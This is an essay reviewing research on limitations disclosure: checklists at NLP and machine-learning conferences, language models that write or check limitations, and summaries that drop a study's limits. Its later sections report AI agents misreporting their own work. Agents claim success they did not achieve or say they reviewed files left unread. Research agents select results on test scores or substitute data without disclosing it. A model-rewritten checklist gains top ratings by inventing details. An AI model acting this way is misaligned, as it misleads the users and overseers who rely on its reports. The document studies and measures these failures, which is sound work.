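Even so, the paper's abstract recommends a minimum word count. Authors could easily meet it by padding a weak reason, which would make the text look more thorough without telling readers anything new. A minimum that applied only to "no" would also make "N/A" more attractive, since "N/A" requires no reason. In the main program, 31% of answers were already "N/A", compared with 11% that were "no". NeurIPS avoids this problem by requiring a reason for "N/A" too.

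Requiring a reason, which Jinnath and Zhao also recommend, makes more sense. The form could also ask whether the authors did something without reporting it, did not do it, or believe the question doesn't apply. A "no" currently covers at least the first two, which mean very different things for a study's quality.

#### Risks

The checklist asks every author, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Jinnath and Zhao overstate the responses when they report that 53% of main-program authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. They count only 223 "no" answers, about 12% of the papers, so most of the 53% apparently chose "N/A". An author who chooses "N/A" may have considered the risks and found none, or may not have thought about them. Even "no" means only that the paper doesn't discuss risks, and its authors may still believe there are some.

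The "yes" answers may also overstate how many papers discuss risks. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical problems, but they did not count how often this happened. It is safer to say that at least half of the papers did not claim to discuss risks, although the question is compulsory, and that some of the papers that did were wrong.

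#### Contradictory answers

Some checklists contain contradictory answers. An author might answer that the team neither used nor created any code, data or models, and then answer "yes" when asked whether the paper documents them. The abstract says 6% of checklists are contradictory, but the detailed results give 15.5% for the main program and 18.1% for Findings. The higher figures are more credible because the results include the underlying count for the main program, 281 of 1,809 checklists.

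A contradiction between two checklist answers is unusually good evidence of inaccuracy, because readers can find it without opening the paper and at least one of the answers is usually wrong. But the form itself causes some contradictions. Authors who report using no annotators or human subjects may still truthfully answer "yes" to a later question about consent, because that question covers anyone whose data they used.

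Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the detailed questions when an author answers "no" to the general one. This would remove the contradictions but might not make the answers more accurate. An author who wrongly denied using any data would skip six questions, and the published form would no longer show that anything was wrong. It would be better to warn the author to reconsider both answers.

### Whether publishing the answers improved them

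Publishing the checklists did not prevent obvious faults. One in ten of the required reasons was blank, and about one in six checklists contained a contradiction. Reviewers could have flagged the blank reasons under the rules, and ACL Rolling Review tells them to excuse only minor, honest mistakes. The conferences enforce the limitations section almost perfectly, perhaps because anyone can see at once whether a paper has one.

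The answers might still have been worse if they had not been published. Jinnath and Zhao had no private answers to the same form to compare them with. Magnusson and colleagues had private answers, but to an older checklist with different questions. The threat of rejection also began only about six months before the announcement that EMNLP would publish the answers, so either the threat or publication could explain any improvement in 2025.

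It is also uncertain how many authors knew in advance that their answers would become public. Jinnath and Zhao believe that authors knew this when they submitted. ACL Rolling Review's call for papers said that ACL would resume publishing checklists in 2025. But the EMNLP announcement was addressed to people "planning to commit". Authors commit their papers after review, so some may have completed the checklist before they heard that it would be published.

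ACL Rolling Review could investigate this with data it already holds. It has used the same form in many review cycles, most of them before the announcement. Researchers could count blank reasons and contradictions in each cycle and use an interrupted time series to look for a sudden change. They would need to include rejected papers, which the published set leaves out, and treat the December 2024 penalty as a separate change.

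Such a study would still not show whether the "yes" answers are true. Jinnath and Zhao have linked many of these answers to the sections authors cited, but have not yet checked whether those sections support the answers. They found that authors often cited the same few sections repeatedly. In one checklist, more than 40 references pointed to fewer than five sections. This can be legitimate, because one section on experiments may answer several questions, but it makes the answers slow to verify.

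Now that the checklists are published, anyone can at least compare an EMNLP 2025 checklist with the paper it describes. Magnusson and colleagues had needed the organizers' permission to use anonymous answers, which they could not compare with the papers.

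## Language models that write, summarize and check limitations

Comparing a checklist with the paper it describes takes people a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. They have also used models to write the limitations that authors leave out. Many readers now learn about papers from AI summaries, which can omit limitations that the authors stated. All of these uses concern the weaknesses of other people's research, not of an AI system's own work.

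### Imitating the limitations that authors state

The NLP conferences' limitations rule gave researchers thousands of limitations sections to study. For *LimGen*, Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra (2024) collected 4,068 papers from conferences in 2022 and 2023, removed the limitations sections, and trained several small models to write them from the rest of each paper.

They judged the results in three ways and got different answers. Software that measured how closely the output matched the meaning of each paper's own limitations section found little difference between the systems. Two people read the output for 50 papers and found that 70% of the best system's limitations made sense, compared with 20% of the weakest system's. GPT-4 gave the best system 4.1 out of 5, but it tended to give high marks to general limitations even when they were wrong for the paper.

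Faizullah and colleagues also ran their best system on their own paper. One of the limitations it generated was "The authors do not use adequate evaluation metrics." This is true by their own account, but the same criticism would apply to many other papers on text generation.

A more basic problem is scoring models against the authors' text. In the invented depression trial, the authors wrote only that their sample might not generalize. A model that produced the same sentence would score almost perfectly, while one that pointed out the 300 missing patients would score almost nothing.

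Boilerplate will also often score best when a model cannot deduce a paper's stated limitations from the rest of the text. Faizullah and colleagues read 60 of the papers and found only 12 in which a reader could fully deduce them. Nearly two thirds of limitations sections at these conferences mention a limit of scope, so "the authors tested only a few datasets" would match many of them.

### Adding reviewers' criticisms to the answer key

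*BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) made the answer key less dependent on authors' candor by adding the criticisms in public peer reviews to the limitations stated in 2,802 NeurIPS papers. On average, it extracted about eight limitations from a paper and ten from its reviews.

They also stopped relying on shared wording. Words such as "bias", "dataset" and "generalizability" appear in most limitations sections, so a generic statement can have much of its wording in common with a specific one. Instead, a language model compares every generated limitation with every limitation in the answer key and decides whether the two are similar. The main score is coverage:

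C = (1/m) Σₖ maxₗ S(aₖ, bₗ)

Here a₁ to aₘ are the limitations in the answer key, and each bₗ is a generated limitation. S is 1 if the judging model rates the pair as similar and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of limitations in the answer key that match at least one generated limitation. In 2025, GPT-4o mini covered 62% of the limitations that NeurIPS authors stated and 57% of those that reviewers raised.

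With this method, a model gets credit for finding the missing patients if a reviewer noticed them too. But boilerplate can also score well, because the judging model matches items by similar content or topic. "Some data were missing" might match a detailed criticism of the 300 losses. The formula also doesn't penalize wrong answers, so adding items can raise coverage but never lower it, which favors long lists of common complaints.

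A later system was designed to write less generic limitations. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, write that a single prompt often produces vague criticism or repeats what a paper's authors have already stated. They divided the task among several copies of a model. One collects weaknesses that authors mention anywhere in the paper, one looks for flaws in the method, one writes as a peer reviewer, and one compares the paper with related work. Another merges their lists.

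This raised the coverage of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, from 49% to 65%, though some of the gain may come from longer lists. With a single prompt, the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 62%, compared with GPT-4o mini's 49%, which is hard to explain if coverage measures insight. In another experiment, the researchers had Llama revise its limitations after feedback. Coverage fell from 66% to 54%, but the share of generated limitations that matched something authors or reviewers had written rose from 37% to 45%.

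Al Azher and colleagues argue that some of these may be valid points that nobody had raised. That is plausible, but measuring coverage does not show which are new insights and which are false complaints.

### Planting a known flaw

Researchers can be clearer about which flaws a model should find if they add the flaws to a good paper themselves. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this to build the LimitGen benchmark, introduced in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* They chose 500 well-written language-processing papers from the spring of 2024 and had GPT-4o edit them, with each edit introducing one of 11 types of flaw. Experts checked the edits and corrected some of them, and the final set has 1,000 flawed versions.

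One of the edited papers presents UniMEEC, a system that identifies emotions in conversations and their causes. The original compares UniMEEC with several earlier systems on two datasets and reports improvements of 1.99% and 1.85%. GPT-4o removed every comparison but kept the reported improvements, so readers can't tell what UniMEEC improved on. According to the answer key, the missing comparisons make it difficult to show that the method works.

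A model receives the edited paper and the general area of the flaw, here experimental design, and lists three limitations. "The paper reports an improvement without naming the systems it beat" would clearly succeed. "The authors should compare their method with more systems" also identifies the right type of flaw, though it would fit many papers. "The authors should use more datasets" would miss the flaw.

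People judged whether each response named the right type of flaw. GPT-4o then scored how specific the response was and how well it matched the answer key, giving zero to responses that missed the flaw type. The models all date from 2024.

| Who looked for the flaw | Found the right type | Average content score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 82% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o with related papers to consult | 62% | 1.7 |
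| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 1.2 |
| Several copies of GPT-4o mini | 55% | 1.8 |
| Several copies of GPT-4o mini, with related papers | 73% | 2.1 |

The percentages can overstate how well a model identifies flaws, because each area has only two to four types of flaw and three stock complaints could often include the right one. Even when GPT-4o got the type right, it was usually much vaguer than the experts. By the automated count, it found the right type in 52% of papers, which means the content scores for its successful responses averaged about 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.1 for the experts' successful responses.

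The experts' 82% probably overstates what an ordinary reviewer would achieve. It comes from two people who attempted 50 papers and had helped build the benchmark, so they knew what kinds of flaws to expect. The results also do not show how often a model would raise the same complaint about the unedited paper, which a journal would need to know before relying on a model.

The UniMEEC example also shows that this method can plant a flaw in a paper's reporting when the experiment itself was sound on that point. The team did compare its system with others, and the edit only hid that fact. A model that notices the gap has found incomplete reporting, which is still useful.

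### Subtler flaws and newer models

The most recent scores come from *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026), which tests whether models can recognize a flawed experiment before anyone runs it. The researchers turned experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers into proposals of about 1,000 words, then made a second version of each with a flaw in the method. The edit typically changed only 2% of the text. In one common type of flaw, the experiment changes something else along with the method under test, so nobody could tell which change caused the result.

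A model sees both versions and chooses the sounder one. It then chooses again with the order reversed, and gets credit only if it is right both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Its Fable 5 succeeded on 79.6% of the pairs it answered, or 73.5% if refusals count as errors. The older Opus 4.6 managed 43%, often because it changed its answer when the order changed. (Three of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship program.)

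These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary flaws, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. They also estimate, based on a check by people with graduate training, that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, so even an excellent judge would fall short of 100%. They did not measure how well people do on this task.

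Having two versions to compare makes the task easier than real reviewing, because a journal has no flawless copy of a manuscript to compare it with. When models rated each proposal separately, which is closer to what a journal does, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher rating in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Some of the errors matter especially for rules that require authors to disclose limitations. One flawed proposal let information leak into the training data through image captions. A model identified the leak but chose that version because the leak was "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure". Models also wrongly treated extra detail and common practice as rigor. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to reward openness about limitations, but a leak makes a result unreliable even if it is disclosed. A model that reviews papers could therefore reward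 a paper for disclosing a flaw without counting the flaw against it.

On a set of difficult pairs, models did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one version had a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. This suggests that a model asked about data leakage will find more of it than a model asked about general weaknesses. But every pair in this test included a flawed version, and the same prompt could produce false complaints about sound papers.

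### Summaries that drop the limits

A limitation that authors state well can still disappear when a model summarizes the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

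- It described a result as true of a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many people or which ones.
- It put a finding in the present tense, so that it no longer referred only to the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

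Peters and Chin-Yee also tested whether telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies would help. The table gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had one. They tested GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and the other models in March 2025.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
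| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across the models, the request for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude improved, and the improvement is small enough that it could be chance. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one. The instruction also didn't mention scope, so a model could have followed it by getting the numbers right. Nobody seems to have tested telling models to keep the population, dose and duration instead.

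The measure can count a change of tense as a broader conclusion. One summary counted as broader because it stated that coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not". In the detailed results for the older models, every condition has as many summaries with a newly broad conclusion as summaries that switched from past to present tense. The main measure may therefore largely reflect tense, and some of the changes it counts would mislead few readers.

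Even so, human experts did better by this measure. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The experts know their field and write for colleagues, so a university press office might not have done as well.

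No direct replication seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 have the same tendency. The related evidence is mixed. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested models from November 2025 on a consensus statement about rehabilitation after knee injuries and found what its title reports. But a consensus statement is already largely general advice, so a summary of one can omit fewer limits of scope than a summary of a trial.

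*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence. When asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms, GPT-5 wrote that there were no randomized trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". Similarly, most of the medical authors who disclosed limitations in the 2007 sample left their conclusions unchanged.

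A model may also never see the limitations, because paywalls often block the full text and authors rarely mention limitations in abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. The study used one model and one publisher's journals.

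### The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant

The best-documented attempt to have a model check authors' disclosures took place before the 2024 NeurIPS deadline, when Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors a tool based on GPT-4 (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). For each of the 15 checklist questions, the model received the paper and the author's answer and justification. It looked for discrepancies, suggested improvements and rated the answer as either fine or in need of improvement, but reviewers never saw the results.

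Authors volunteered 234 submissions from 184 different papers, because some used the assistant more than once. Of the 63 people who completed surveys both before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. The share who found it useful was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who had expected to. Volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic about such a tool than other authors, and most did not answer the second survey.

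The assistant rated every submission "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half of them on 12 or more. Authors can't easily find a serious problem among so many warnings. Goldberg and colleagues had anticipated this and instructed the model to focus on significant improvements, evidently without much success.

Authors described problems with the tool in 52 survey responses. Twenty reported inaccurate feedback and 14 found it too strict. The feedback often requested information already in the paper. The tool treated one author's thought experiment as a real experiment and requested details of the setup. It treated another paper as having used human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability", which in machine learning means how well people can understand a model. The tool processed only text, so it could miss information in figures and tables.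 Three authors got different feedback when they resubmitted the same paper.

These complaints do not give an error rate, because the survey did not ask about each question separately. They also include only the mistakes authors noticed and reported, and an author would have little reason to complain if the assistant approved a wrong answer.

Authors mainly revised their checklists. Of the 35 survey responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned more detailed justifications and six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing power. At most two mentioned a better discussion of limitations. In the 40 cases where authors resubmitted a paper, they changed at least one justification in 39 and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length.

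Longer justifications may help readers find information, but they don't show that the papers improved. Goldberg and colleagues had no comparison group, and authors who resubmit a draft just before a deadline would probably have revised it anyway. The ratings are also weak evidence of improvement. When authors changed a justification, the rating improved 13% of the time and got worse 5% of the time. When they changed neither the answer nor the justification, the rating still went up or down 19% of the time.

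### Better ratings for an unchanged paper

Goldberg and colleagues then tested what might happen if a conference used the assistant to enforce its checklist. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions to get better ratings. GPT-4o received the assistant's feedback and had three attempts, but it could not change the papers. They then had the assistant rate the best-rated version of each justification several more times, so that a single lucky rating would not count as success.

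Ratings improved on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were invented. One described computer hardware that did not appear in the paper, and another gave a placeholder web address as the location of the code. The assistant gave both justifications its top rating.

The assistant could have caught the invented hardware, because it had the paper and its task was to look for discrepancies. A better model might catch it, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with a model from 2026. The assistant would have had to open the link to catch the false address, because a well-formed address looks the same whether or not it leads to any code.

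The NeurIPS authors who used the tool had little reason to cheat, since only they saw the ratings. If a rating could lead to rejection, many more would have a reason to ask a model for wording that passes. In the *BMJ Open* trial, the person checking the papers asked authors to add missing information to the manuscript. If an automated checker accepts a justification instead, the manuscript still lacks that information.

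### Error rates for narrower checks

Models do best when the question is simple and the answer is in one place. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Analysis of results in the ML research field*, Predoi (2026) tested how well a model could find the limitations stated in 78 papers.

| Task | Share of stated limitations found | Share of extracted text that was correct |
|---|---|---|
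| Papers with a limitations section | 91% | 71% |
| Papers without one | 71% | 69% |

The model was always right about whether a paper had a limitations section. It was less reliable at extracting the limitations themselves, and in papers without such a section it often extracted plans for future work instead. This is an easy mistake because authors often mention future work right after a limitation. The sample is small, and papers without a section may also state their limitations less clearly. Still, the results suggest that a required heading makes limitations easier for software to find, as it probably does for people.

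In 2025, Srinivasan and colleagues reported an error rate for GPT-4o-mini on CONSORT that would mean two or three wrong judgments per paper in a 30-item check, plus three that were only partly right. A journal that automatically rejected papers based on such checks would treat many authors unfairly.

The same error rate may be acceptable if a person verifies each complaint before the authors see it. Much of the time spent on the check at *BMJ Open* presumably went into searching for information. A model could shorten the search by quoting the relevant passage or reporting that it found none. The person would lose some time on false complaints, but false approvals are more dangerous because nobody would look at those items again.

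### What a checker can establish from the text

A model that reads only the paper can show that a required section is missing, that two statements contradict each other, or that nothing in the paper supports a checklist answer. It can also find some flaws in a study's design if the authors describe the design accurately. An editor can verify these problems by reading the same passage, so the model can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

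A model's approval is much less useful than a verified complaint, because the hypothetical machine-learning team that hid nine of its ten runs could still get approval. In the depression trial, a model could calculate from the published numbers that the drug's benefit might disappear if the 300 missing patients were counted, but it could not tell whether the paper gave the true reasons why patients left. A more capable model would not solve either problem, because the missing facts are in the teams' records, not in the papers.

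Text-only checks could make false reports harder to spot. Careless authors sometimes leave blank answers and contradictions, as some did in the EMNLP 2025 checklists. If authors can run the same checker before they submit, they can remove these signs of carelessness without correcting anything in the research.

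## What AI research systems disclose about their own work

An AI system reporting on research it has just done has an advantage over a model reading someone else's paper, because the commands it ran, the errors it met and the files it skipped are usually still in its context. They are often also in a log that other people can open, so outsiders can compare the report with what the system did, which is rarely possible with human authors.

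### Reports on finished work

Most measurements concern coding agents, which edit files and run programs for a developer and then report on the result. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations against the agents' recorded actions. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

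The agents had usually done real work. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done," so the user's problem remained.

Yang and colleagues' 37% includes both false claims and claims that might be true but that the agent had not established. It is not a rate of lying, because many of these agents may have believed their reports.

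*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a more demanding test, asking them to review collections of 100 to 519 files, which contained planted defects, and to report how they had scoped the review. In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. The table shows what agents reported in those runs and how many planted defects they missed.

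| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have covered every file | 52.8% | 58% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% | 42% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% | 77% |
| (Complete reviews, for comparison) | – | 32% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing mathematical proofs, where the defects were hard to find. These agents did not improve their reviews by admitting the gap, but they did warn users not to rely on those reviews.

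These rates should not be applied to ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

Getting agents to do more of the work reduced misleading reports overall, but it did not make the agents more candid about incomplete work. In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to share the review with subagents, helpers that each take part of a task, and barred others from doing so. With subagents, more reviews were complete, so the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report fell from 46% to 31%. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

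AI companies have started to measure this behavior in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card lists a rate of dishonest summaries of coding work of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the test by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The two tests measure different things, so a low rate on one type of task is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

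Even an accurate report leaves out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports from 5,115 sessions mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions taken. This is partly unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. It is more worrying that agents said they had not done something in only 5.3% of claims. Human authors seldom volunteer such statements either, although the Nature checklist led many to state that they had not blinded an experiment.

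### Undisclosed choices in AI-written papers

Some AI systems carry out a whole research project and write the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of colored shapes.

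In one experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test its method. The names did not indicate difficulty, but a high previous score suggested that a dataset was easy. When The AI Scientist v2 was given the previous scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it was not. Agent Laboratory did not favor easy datasets, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. Neither ease nor list position is a good reason to choose a dataset, and readers could not detect either pattern from a paper that only named the four datasets.

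In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether systems looked at the test answers. They randomly made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong, so an honest method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 scored at least 97% in four of its 20 runs. In these runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, rather than looking at the answers, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither.

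The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory also run several experiments and select the most promising one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this selection step five finished experiments, then reversed their test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never selected that experiment before the reversal but selected it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%. Researchers are supposed to keep test data for a final check, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck. A system that selects on test scores and reports only the winner does much the same thing as the invented team that hid nine of its ten runs.

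More recent agents have done this too. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied 135 papers that nine agents wrote on 15 open research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the papers in an integrity audit. That pass rate is uncertain, because a different judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. To find out what went wrong, people traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

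Simply searching the files for each number would miss most of these errors. In the data that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled, 87–95% of the misattributed numbers were in the files, so a search would have accepted them.

Rerunning the code does not always reveal problems. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 repositories of agent-written research and found at least one conflict between the claims and the code in 28. The most common conflict was code that implemented a substantially different method from the one described. In eight repositories, the code reproduced the reported numbers even though it did not match the claims.

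AI agents sometimes report their results without overselling them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which a review found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results. Seven of the 11 people surveyed had expected cherry-picking or similar practices. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents are this candid.

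### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues also tested how well another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could act as an auditor and find four flaws: a poor choice of datasets, leaked test data, misused measures, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. For each flaw, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws by hand because the two systems rarely or never produced them.

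| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as guessing. The same model did better when it also had the logs and code, so the improvement came from the additional material. It helped most with leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. But the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects, which would be too many for a journal that rejected papers automatically. Newer models may do better.

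An auditor also needs to know what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave coding agents' reports and the records of the agents' work to GPT-6 Astra. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when asked only whether it could find any, and 87%, with fewer false alarms, when told to check observations, sources of evidence, claims of success and technical explanations. The same team chose those categories and labeled the claims, which may have favored the second method.

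Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether the text around a number points to the right result in the agent's files. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified less than a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others were traceable too. A journal could use such a program to reduce the number of claims that people have to check, but not as evidence that the rest were invented.

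### Checklists at a conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, accepted only papers with an AI system as the main author. Each submission had to include two completed checklists, one adapted from the NeurIPS checklist and one recording how much of the work AI had done. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete, without review.

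Of the other 253, 57% stated that AI had done most of the work at every stage, from hypothesis to manuscript, and about 23% stated that it had done at least 95% at every stage. Bianchi and colleagues do not report whether these answers were accurate or how authors answered the NeurIPS questions. Nor do they say whether the AI systems or their human co-authors filled in the forms. The checklists and papers are public, so other researchers could investigate.

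Other checks suggest that the forms did not make authors very careful. When software searched the web for every reference, only about 44% of the papers had none flagged as suspicious, though some of the flagged references may exist but be hard to find. All three AI reviewers of one paper found that its abstract did not match its content, a problem that the NeurIPS checklist specifically covers.

The most informative answers came from an open question about the limitations of the AI models. Many authors described invented references, claims too strong for the evidence, and faulty code. These answers seem to come from the human co-authors, who were criticizing the AI's work more than their own. Systematic reviewers similarly find it easier to disclose weaknesses in the evidence than in their own process.

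### Statements about the use of AI

ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, required authors in 2026 to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for its output. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use, which does not count toward the page limit. These disclosures are easy to confuse with limitations statements.

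ICLR requires authors to disclose whether AI helped with tasks such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, writing proofs or interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for drafting the paper or editing code. Its template provides a paragraph with blanks for the tasks, which ICLR calls "boilerplate", and a sentence stating that the authors have reviewed all AI-assisted work.

Authors can accurately disclose which AI tools they used without reporting what went wrong. For example, if an AI agent runs an experiment ten times and writes up only the best run, the paper's human authors could truthfully state that they used AI to implement the method and interpret the results without mentioning the other nine runs.

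The template could reveal more in the part where authors can explain how they checked the AI's work, for example by having two people test the code. ICLR also warns that it may reject a paper over a substantial falsehood that an AI produced, which gives authors a reason to do such checks.

### Free-form and structured reports

An AI system can describe its work in its own words or in a structured self-report, which must answer fixed questions. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, compared the two on 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. An attachment might be missing, for example, or a test program might have crashed. Six models responded to each task under three sets of instructions:

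- an ordinary request for an accurate and helpful answer
- the same request with an instruction not to claim anything unsupported and to disclose the problem
- a form with four required fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action

| Share of responses | Ordinary request | Told to be transparent | Four-field form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented a detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
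| Useful | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The form nearly eliminated false reports in this test, but the ordinary request produced many of them only in certain tasks. In the first three models tested, the rate of false reports under the ordinary request was 85% when the user demanded a choice between answers and also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. It was close to zero when the user applied no pressure. The form therefore seems to help models resist pressure to misreport.

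Every task also involved a failure, so a model that always reported failure would never have falsely claimed success. Zhu and colleagues could find out whether the form makes models deny real successes only by adding tasks in which the tools worked. They also changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, got a much less encouraging result with a problem that was harder to notice. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 100 logs in which an agent had made a narrow database query and then a broader one. Only the broader query could answer the user's question, and it never returned any results. A candid answer would say that the data were missing.

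Rocchia had the model answer and then fill in a form with a section for anything unresolved. The model disclosed the missing data on the form in 29 of 100 logs, compared with five when it used a shorter form without that section. A second run gave nearly the same figures. But in 71 logs, the model used the section to say that nothing was unresolved.

The form also revealed nothing that the answer had left out. In the second run, the form disclosed the missing data in 30 logs, and the written answer also mentioned it in all 30. In the 70 logs where the answer omitted the problem, the form omitted it too. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the request helped more, reducing the share of answers that omitted the problem from 73% to 9%, though most of these answers still used the old data, with a caveat.

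The model could apparently recognize the problem. In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked it directly whether any query had left data missing, and it answered "yes" for all 110 logs. None of the logs was complete, so a tendency to answer "yes" may have contributed. Still, the contrast resembles Horton's experience with contributors to *Lancet* papers, who admitted weaknesses when questioned that they had left out of the articles.

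Several differences could explain why the form worked so much better for Zhu and colleagues. Their models received an explicit failure message, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had to detect that something was missing. Rocchia's form also made it easy to avoid a substantive answer, much like "N/A" on a conference checklist. Rocchia tested only one model on one kind of problem. However, the disappointing result is more credible because Rocchia developed the tool that the longer form came from.

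A stricter approach is to reject any claim of success that lacks evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Its claims matched the verified results only after the agent's developer added checks that it had to pass. Eight tasks is a very small sample, but medical journals had a similar experience, in which requesting a checklist did much less than having someone check the answers.

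### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which worked as follows:

1. The model answers a request as usual.
2. A new message tells it to write a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction and goal, stated or implied, that the answer should have met.
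4. It judges whether the answer met each one and explains why.
5. It lists anything it was unsure about and any difficult judgment calls.
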